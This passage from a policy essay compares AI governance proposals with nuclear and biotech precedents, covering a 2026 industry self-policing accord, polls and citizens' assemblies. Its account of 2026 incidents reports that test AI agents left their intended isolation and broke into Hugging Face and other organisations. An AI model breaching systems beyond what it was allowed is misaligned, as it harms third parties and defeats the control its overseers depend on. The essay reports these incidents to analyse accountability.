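The Force followed an agreement that Trump signed on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists its main steps: each company will set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor check them, and form a board committee to study the auditors' reports. The companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

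The accord resembles delegated oversight, except that no agency gave the AI companies these tasks, so none can take them back. The FAA, by contrast, could take back the work it had delegated to Boeing, and sometimes did.

The company hires its auditor. Public companies also hire the accountants who audit their books, but those accountants work to legal standards, and a regulator can punish them. An AI auditor who wants to be rehired has less protection from company pressure. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's board, and the accord's main steps do not include publishing them.

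The accord has no penalty for a company that fails the audit or never holds one. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism. Investors or consumers might sue a company that broke a public promise, but only if they found out about the breach.

The administration followed up on 3 December, when it met the companies and agreed deadlines with them, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire an auditor and form an internal monitoring team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim to" have met by the January deadline. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start. Deadlines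 make broken promises easier to notice, and the accord says Congress might later turn its steps into law.

Two companies have promised a form of oversight that could be stronger. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Evaluators who are present while staff train a model may notice problems that an auditor reading documents afterwards would miss. But the arrangement is still voluntary, and its value will depend on whether the evaluators can publish what they find without the company's consent. Even then, they would have no power to stop a model, unlike the citizens' board in Slovic's study, which could shut the plant.

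### Who answered for the 2026 incidents?

In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. An agent is a program that works through a long task without a person directing each step. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April.

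Of Bovens's three parts of accountability, OpenAI did best on information after the Hugging Face attack. It published a technical report in August, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its own findings the same day. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. These details were embarrassing, and no law had given METR a right to look for them. But the public learned about the warnings inside OpenAI from the New York Times, which reported, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored its employees' security concerns months before the attack (cited in Duball).

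The questioning was patchier. A senator opened an inquiry in September, but the United States has no AI regulator that was required to investigate, as the NRC would be after a reactor accident. Trump suggested that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse AI. In June he had already ordered prosecutors to prioritize cases in which someone uses AI to break into computers. That approach suits cases where a criminal sends an agent to steal data, but it fits poorly when a company loses control of an agent during a test, because hacking laws generally depend on intent. The Justice Department's new AI unit, announced in November, also concentrates on foreign agents, criminals and fraudsters.

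A court may have to decide whether OpenAI is responsible. Lawyers have filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law, arguing that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company. The court can compel OpenAI to hand over records and can award damages, which no body in Washington has clearly been able to do over this attack. Unlike the Calvert Cliffs lawsuit, which rested on a clear legal duty, this one will test whether an old law applies to a new kind of accident.

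OpenAI has also imposed some consequences on itself. On 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman said the next day that pacing progress sometimes meant not training a model. The company deserves some credit for this, but it chose when to stop and will choose when to resume.

### What people want from a regulator

Polls consistently find that most people want rules for AI, but the results are less clear on who should enforce them. All the surveys in the table came before the attack on Hugging Face, so support for rules may have strengthened since.

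| Poll | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 5,410 US adults, August 2024 | Is the greater worry that government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | 21% too far, 58% not far enough |
| Pew Research Center | The same people | How much confidence do you have in the government to regulate AI effectively? | 62% little or none |
| Pew Research Center | The same people | How much confidence do you have in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly? | 59% little or none |
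| Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute | 3,513 UK residents, late 2024 | What would make you more comfortable with AI? | 72% chose laws and regulation |
| Gallup | 3,128 US adults, April and May 2025 | Should government keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development is slower? | 80% yes |

The first two Pew results are easy to misread when someone quotes only one. A campaigner for regulation can cite the 58 per cent, and an opponent can cite the 62 per cent who doubt the government would regulate well. Many people evidently want somebody to control the companies but do not expect the government to manage it.

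Answers about trust probably also reflect people's opinions of whoever is in power. In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. The median share across those countries who trusted the European Union was 53 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. Among Americans, 44 per cent trusted their own country and 47 per cent did not. Republicans, whose party had just won the presidency, were considerably more trusting than Democrats.

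In these questions, the pollsters did not name CAISI, the EU AI Office or any other body that oversees frontier AI. Most people have probably never heard of them, so an agency cannot treat demand for regulation as support for itself. Gallup also mentioned no drawback except slower development. Support might fall if people thought American rules would help China, which is the drawback Trump talks about most.

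### The argument over the American approach

Supporters of the American approach say the public is safest if the United States stays ahead and leaves the models to the people who understand them. Trump told reporters that the models are so complex that it is very hard for an outsider to "get into these models." The Atomic Energy Commission's lawyers made a similar argument about reactors in 1956, and they were partly right. Government AI testers are short of money and staff, and a slow licensing system could easily be out of date before it approved anything. Shri Narayanan, an electrical engineer at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety.

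Clayton's claim about being first is also serious. If a less careful country built the most powerful systems, Americans would face the dangers without any say over the people in charge. But this argument applies most strongly to threats from abroad. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a leading American company, and staying ahead would not have stopped them. If companies cut testing short to stay ahead, such accidents could become more likely.

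Critics object that a few executives and appointees are deciding how much danger everyone else should accept. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, doubted that the leading laboratories' intentions match the public's interest closely enough to justify relying so heavily on self-policing. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wanted legal liability and regulation because the public bears the consequences of the companies' race. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed the accord and advises the president on AI, while his company sells the chips the race depends on.

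The complaint that the decision-makers are "unelected" fits some of these bodies better than others. Americans elected Trump and Vance, and the Senate confirmed Clayton as intelligence chief. On Chief Justice Roberts's view of accountability, a task force that the president can dismiss is more democratic than an independent commission. European voters did not directly elect the officials at the AI Office, but an elected parliament debated and passed the law they enforce. The accord's signatories agreed its terms among themselves, without a vote in any legislature, and residents near a data centre or users of Hugging Face had no chance to object first.

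Some of those residents do have leverage, because AI companies need land, power and local permits for their data centres. Supporters of both parties have opposed the centres, and Trump said the executives had agreed to respond by giving more money to local schools or helping to lower energy costs. Suffolk County had similar leverage at Shoreham. But a town that blocks a data centre has no influence over how the company tests its models, and the company can build elsewhere.

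Congress could give the public a more direct say, but it has not agreed on a federal law. In September the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that changes in the technology had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Democrats then won majorities in the November elections, and Engadget expects them to investigate the companies' conduct over the past two years.

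## Lessons proposed for governing advanced AI

The United States has no federal law on frontier AI, so the design of an American regulator is still undecided. No international agency inspects AI companies. Former officials, philosophers and company executives have proposed ways to fill both gaps. Most model their proposed institution on an older one and hope that people would accept it as legitimate.

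### Separating promotion from control

The best-known lesson from the Atomic Energy Commission is that an agency should not both promote a technology and control it. Law and Ho raised this issue for AI by looking at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which still does both.

The nuclear cases only partly support the rule that an agency should not both promote and regulate a technology. The NRC never had a duty to promote nuclear power, but it was putting the issuing of licences ahead of safety at the time of Three Mile Island. Japan's new regulator has done better since 2012, but the government also restricted the regulator's staff from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power, and its commissioners debate in public. Splitting an AI agency into a promoter and a regulator would probably achieve little without similar rules.

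AI also differs from nuclear power in who promotes it. The AEC paid for reactor research and employed many of the experts. AI companies now employ most of the experts, own the models and raise their own money. Even if a government took every promotional duty away from its AI regulator, the regulator could still depend on the industry for staff, data and access.

An international agency has a better reason than a national one to combine assistance with inspection, because countries accept the IAEA's inspections partly in return for its help with civilian nuclear technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar exchange for an International AI Agency, which would share research and access to AI with its members and check that they follow safety rules.

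### A regulator the industry pays for

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a testing body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The brokers fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Under Hassabis's plan, AI companies would submit models for up to thirty days of testing before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of releasing them in the United States. Three days after he published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one.

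In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, three analysts, two of them former government AI officials, call the plan's basic form reasonable. They think its success depends on five questions the plan leaves open. Each question has a counterpart in the older cases.

| Open question | Danger the analysts see | A similar problem in an earlier case |
|---|---|---|
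| Independence | Companies would pay their own examiners, as bond issuers paid the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis | Boeing employees who acted for the FAA kept worries about MCAS inside the company |
| National security | The body would hold secrets that spies want, and could turn into an arm of the intelligence services | The AEC kept its safety panel's doubts about Fermi 1 confidential |
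| Legitimacy | The tests might cover what companies and security agencies fear, but not jobs, privacy or inequality | The Cambridge board could consider only public health |
| Access and talent | Examiners would see only what companies chose to show them, and few experts work elsewhere | About 45 FAA staff supervised a Boeing unit of 1,500 |
| Measurement | A certificate goes out of date when the system changes | FAA officials approved the pilots' manual without knowing that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful |

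The analysts' main remedy is to separate three jobs: defining safety, building the testing equipment and doing the tests. Companies could pay for equipment that every tester shares, but the work of deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean should be funded only from outside the industry. Japan's experience supports this, because an official safety body there let the power companies write the justification for not planning for a long power cut.

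Industry money does less harm when companies cannot withhold it. Reactor owners' fees cover most of the NRC's costs, but federal law requires the owners to pay. A company that hires its own auditor, as the White House accord allows, has much more leverage over that auditor. The FINRA model would improve on the accord here, because brokers cannot choose a friendlier inspector.

The closest precedent in nuclear power is the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. American plants became much more reliable after it opened, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also inspecting them and could shut them down, so the institute's record is not evidence that an industry body can oversee safety alone.

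The plan gives outsiders little say. FINRA's board has more public governors than industry representatives, though the analysts warn that changes in who fills the public seats can make a board less responsive to the public's priorities. They also expect allied governments to hesitate to accept an industry-funded American body. Foreign regulators used to trust the FAA's judgment because of its decades-long safety record, which a new AI tester would lack.

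### An IAEA for AI

Belfield's plan starts with national law. A company planning to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power would notify its government and submit a risk assessment. Later it might need approval, first to train the model and then to release it. Auditors could check for secret training by sending coded challenges to random chips in a data centre. A chip that failed to respond in time might be running an undeclared job.

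The international agency would then harmonize national rules and monitor whether governments enforced them. A treaty would support the agency by barring countries without a certified system from importing the most advanced chips.

Belfield thinks the comparison with nuclear power works because frontier AI needs scarce and visible equipment. Each export-controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips each involve only one to three companies. He expects regulators will need to watch only five to ten developers.

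Chips are in one respect easier to inspect than plutonium, because inspectors can count them individually. A large plutonium plant can lose enough material for several bombs without the loss exceeding its measurement error. However, finding a chip does not reveal what it has been computing. Unlike uranium, a finished model is a file that a thief can copy without removing anything. Counting chips would do nothing about a model that someone had already stolen or published.

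Inspectors in Iraq missed a weapons programme because they checked mainly what the government declared. A frontier data centre should be harder to hide, since Belfield expects one to need about five gigawatts of power by 2030, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. He concedes that his argument would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power or if developers learned to spread training over many small sites.

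The import ban would make joining attractive, so membership would be poor evidence that a country thought the rules were fair. The same is true of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The countries that control the chip supply would be the hardest to punish, just as the IAEA had no power over the United States in 2003.

Belfield's plan built on an executive order, then in force, that required American developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

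### Who should build AGI?

Other proposals concern who builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly all the paid work people do. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill sketches a joint project of democratic governments. He presents it as unfinished and expects many of the details to be wrong.

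His model is Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. The AI project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the work. Leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centres, half of which would be in the United States.

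The United States would own 52 per cent of the project and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would share 10 per cent. Companies, individuals and other countries could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but only countries would vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to build into the system, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

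The second condition is important. If companies and individuals bought the whole 23 per cent, and non-voting shares did not count, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, which is just over two-thirds. The only remaining check would be the need for six of the nine founders to agree.

MacAskill thinks this would be more legitimate than a purely American project. He thinks a project under the United Nations would be more legitimate still, but less feasible. He admits that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world. China could join later, but it would have much the same reason to refuse as the Soviet Union had in 1946, when the Baruch Plan looked like a way to make an American lead permanent.

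In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI development to companies and letting people all over the world buy shares in them. Governments would still regulate the companies but would promise not to seize them. He points out that if the United States nationalised AGI, 95.8 per cent of humanity would have no ownership or influence.

Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to compare how unequally control would be shared. It runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. If Americans shared control equally and nobody else had any, the figure would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, so investor ownership would be slightly less unequal.

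The comparison between the company and a national project treats owning shares as having a say in decisions. An American who owns no shares would have a vote in a national project but none in the company. Shareholders would not have an equal say either, because in Bostrom's illustration some shares carry a thousand votes and others carry one. He acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but asks what realistic alternative would give them more. He suggests that governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf.

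Bostrom wants powerful people to own shares so that they will defend the company's independence, but the shares would also give them a reason to oppose costly safety rules. If the host government invested too, it would profit from the company it was supposed to control, a conflict similar to the AEC's dual mandate.

In November 2024 an American congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) object that secret, centralised development would concentrate power and feed public suspicion. They attribute the public's loss of trust in nuclear power partly to its association with weapons, and would rather copy the Apollo programme, which civilians ran in public.

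The AEC's history partly supports them, since fallout from weapons tests damaged its reputation. But secrecy hurt the agency mainly when people found out about it, so a secret AGI project might be popular for years. The stronger objection is that voters cannot consent to a project they have never heard of, or hold anyone responsible for it. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

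Apollo is an imperfect alternative because it endangered hardly anyone but the astronauts, so it offers little guidance on how to get the public to accept a serious risk. Any AGI project would need to keep some secrets. MacAskill, for instance, proposes encrypting the model and dividing it among the founders so that nobody could steal it or take it over. The project could still publish its test results and the reasons for its decisions.

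### Which decisions suit a citizens' assembly?

None of these plans gives ordinary people much of a role beyond voting or buying shares. Supporters of citizens' assemblies want to involve them more directly, and the strength of the case for this depends on the task.

| Task | Does it suit an assembly? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which risks are worth taking, and for what | Yes | It is largely a question of values, and members can take their time |
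| Finding out why a system failed | No | It needs specialists, speed and often secret information |
| Choosing an emergency response | Only in advance | Members can set limits beforehand, but officials may have to act within hours |
| Judging afterwards whether officials behaved properly | Yes | Members can compare what officials did with the limits they were given |

The older cases fit this division fairly well. The Cambridge board needed four months, and it had that time only because the council had stopped the experiments. At Three Mile Island, even the NRC's specialists misread what was happening, and a panel of new members would not have helped. But the commission that investigated the accident included a resident of nearby Middletown, and it did its job well with a large technical staff and the power to compel testimony.

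Values and technical questions are harder to separate in practice. People's willingness to accept a one-in-a-million risk depends on whether they believe the number, and the public had good reason to doubt the AEC's estimates.

### The assembly in French-speaking Switzerland

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a complete example of such an assembly. The centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of these, 734 answered a survey and 177 offered to take part. The organisers drew 40 of the volunteers by lot, weighting the draw so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics.

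The participants met for four days in November 2025. After hearing from experts and two members of parliament, they listed the issues that mattered to them, narrowed the list to five and voted on the wording of twenty proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for human-made work and an independent body to audit ethical compliance.

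The members chose the issues, so the results are a useful guide to what a company's agenda might miss. The members spent much of their effort on work, education and copyright. None of their proposals sets conditions for releasing a dangerous model, although 63 per cent of those surveyed beforehand were very worried that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable.

The selection was careful, but only about one in forty people invited was willing to give up four days. People on the political right made up a smaller share of the volunteers than of the survey respondents. The weighted draw corrected part of this gap.

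In an exit survey, 39 members rated the organisers' neutrality very highly and on average said they had become more favourable to AI. Support also grew among participants in Britain's hybrid embryo workshops, but in the GM debate people who looked for information themselves became more worried. An AI professor from EPFL gave the main introduction in Lausanne, and one of the proposals calls for secure research funding and names EPFL as a possible recipient. That doesn't prove anyone steered the members, who may have trusted universities already, but a host with nothing to gain would have been better.

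The proposals are not binding, and the centre offers them as a "working basis" for debate. Legal backing would not necessarily give such proposals more influence. Brussels and Wallonia have laws providing for committees that include citizens, but Swissinfo reports that they have started no new committees since 2024, for lack of political will.

### When companies ask the public

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which about 1,000 Americans helped to write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a "constitution", a list of principles. During training, another model compares two possible answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. The paper justifies the experiment by citing a growing consensus that developers should not decide alone how their models behave.

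Participants voted on proposed rules and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed statements they considered irrelevant, unworkable or hateful, which left 275. They then merged duplicates, kept only the statements that both main opinion groups supported, and rewrote these in the form that training required.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on the needs of disabled people. Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. Users found the two models equally helpful and harmless, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories the researchers tested.

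This exercise was more serious than most, because the public's choices changed a working model and Anthropic published its doubtful decisions. But the organisers admitted only people who had recently discussed and read about generative AI, because others had submitted confused statements in a trial. The consensus rule also removed the hardest disagreements. For example, the public's constitution leaves open whether AI should favour the common good or individual liberty. The Warnock committee handled its disagreements better by printing the dissents.

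The lasting effect was small. Anthropic added a principle about disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic wrote its later constitution itself and treats it as the "final authority" on how Claude should behave.

OpenAI kept tighter control of the agenda in its own exercise, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to prompts the company had selected. Their rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time with those of a model applying OpenAI's existing rules. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the rules, decided internally which to adopt, and did not check the final wording with the participants. It said it was less likely to adopt changes to its highest-ranking rules. The company conceded that such an automated process might not be legitimate enough.

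Abiri explains why better procedures might not solve the problem. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like panel that reviews decisions about users' posts, can make the company less arbitrary, but it cannot justify Meta having so much power over speech. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, is more optimistic and sees the board as proof that independent bodies can settle questions that companies handle badly. Rose used to work at Meta and helped build its public forums with Stanford University.

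### A council to choose the constitutions

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that a council of 100 Americans, rather than AI companies, choose the constitutions for AI models. Members would be drawn by lot to serve for two years, and would study AI for three months before selecting three. Laboratories, research groups and members of the public with 100,000 signatures could submit proposed constitutions. The federal government would buy only models that followed one of the three selected.

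The council's choice would bind federal buyers, which puts it well above consultation on Arnstein's ladder. A company could still ignore the council by giving up government contracts. Frazier expects few companies to do so and thinks other large customers would come to prefer the approved models.

Much would depend on who prepared the council. Experts from government and industry would compile its training material, and the federal testing centre would help vet it. The HFEA had a similar problem when it helped write the handouts for its own workshops. The testing centre has since moved closer to the White House, which would make the problem worse.

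A good constitution also does not guarantee that a model will behave well. Frazier calls constitutions very effective, but he wrote in June 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer's hacking incidents. The council could decide how a model should behave, but somebody else would have to test whether the model behaves that way.

### A citizens' track in international talks

In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies proposes connecting local assemblies to international negotiations through "docking points", where officials would commit to hearing and considering the results. Researchers and campaigners published the full plan as the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in July 2026, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). They also hope to use the 2027 AI summit in Geneva.

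Involving the public in AI governance has some official support. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) describes a planning workshop held with the Swiss foreign ministry. The workshop drew on a citizens' track for climate talks launched at COP30 in 2025. Missions Publiques' *A Coalition for Inclusive AI* describes a separate group, backed by France, Switzerland and Britain, that plans deliberations among more than 10,000 people in over 100 countries. The group's first experiment involved 70 students.

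Docking points provide only consultation, because officials can listen and still do nothing. Consultation could still influence democratic governments, as domestic pressure influenced Truman in 1945, but it probably wouldn't influence a government that ignores its people, as Stalin's did.

### Does taking part change anything?

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that public bodies have become good at recording what people say without letting it restrict what the bodies do. Officials can easily count attendance and sort comments into themes, but they have no convenient category for someone who says that the system should not exist, so that objection tends to disappear from the record. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap".

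Researchers examined 22 documents about three American systems: a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, police surveillance in Detroit and surveillance rules in Oakland. Detroit had a fully documented consultation that changed nothing. Oakland did better because a local law gave residents a role in approving surveillance equipment, though campaigners immediately recognised its exception for urgent circumstances as a loophole. The researchers picked the three cases for their differences, so the study cannot establish how common such failures are. But there was a similar problem in Cambridge, where residents who thought gene splicing was wrong in itself had no official way to say so. The Swedish towns that refused a waste repository avoided this problem because the only answer that mattered was yes or no.

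Rose replies that the public should set values and priorities while experts work out how to apply them. He adds that participation builds trust, citing a rise in Taiwanese citizens' trust from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020 after the government introduced new ways to consult them. Taiwan also changed its government in 2016 and controlled Covid-19 well in 2020, so consultation may explain only part of the rise.

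Deliberation is also slow. Bostrom argues that if AI improves very quickly, ordinary rule-making will fall behind and much will depend on the judgement of a few people in key positions. Frazier proposes letting the testing centre recall the council when models change. Assemblies could also set limits in advance. Neither option is as good as Cambridge's power to stop the work while its board decided.

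### Do the historical comparisons hold?

In *AI Needs You* (2024), Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind, presents Britain's Warnock committee as evidence that people with different beliefs can agree on firm limits without stifling research. In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, the historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser are more wary of leaving such limits to experts, citing the long public negotiation around Asilomar and the damage secrecy did in nuclear research.

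Chessen and Martell doubt that AI resembles the atomic bomb at all. They expect AGI to be useful in countless fields, like electricity, rather than to be a single decisive weapon. They also think knowledge about it has already spread too far for anyone to contain. Belfield would answer that AI chips have not spread in the same way.

That disagreement matters a great deal for an inspection agency, which needs something scarce to inspect, but much less for the AEC's lessons about candour. People resented learning that officials had hidden an expert warning about a reactor, and they would probably also resent officials hiding a warning about AI.

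Harding's example is more attractive but harder to copy. Parliament could write the fourteen-day limit into law because days are easy to count. AI has no equally good measure of danger. Belfield uses computing power as a stand-in, and accepts that the threshold would have to keep rising. Parliament also acted about 25 years before scientists could grow embryos to the limit, when no company had billions of pounds at stake in research beyond it. AI companies already have hundreds of millions of users, so the timing looks more like that of GM food, which was already in shops when the government asked for the public's opinion.
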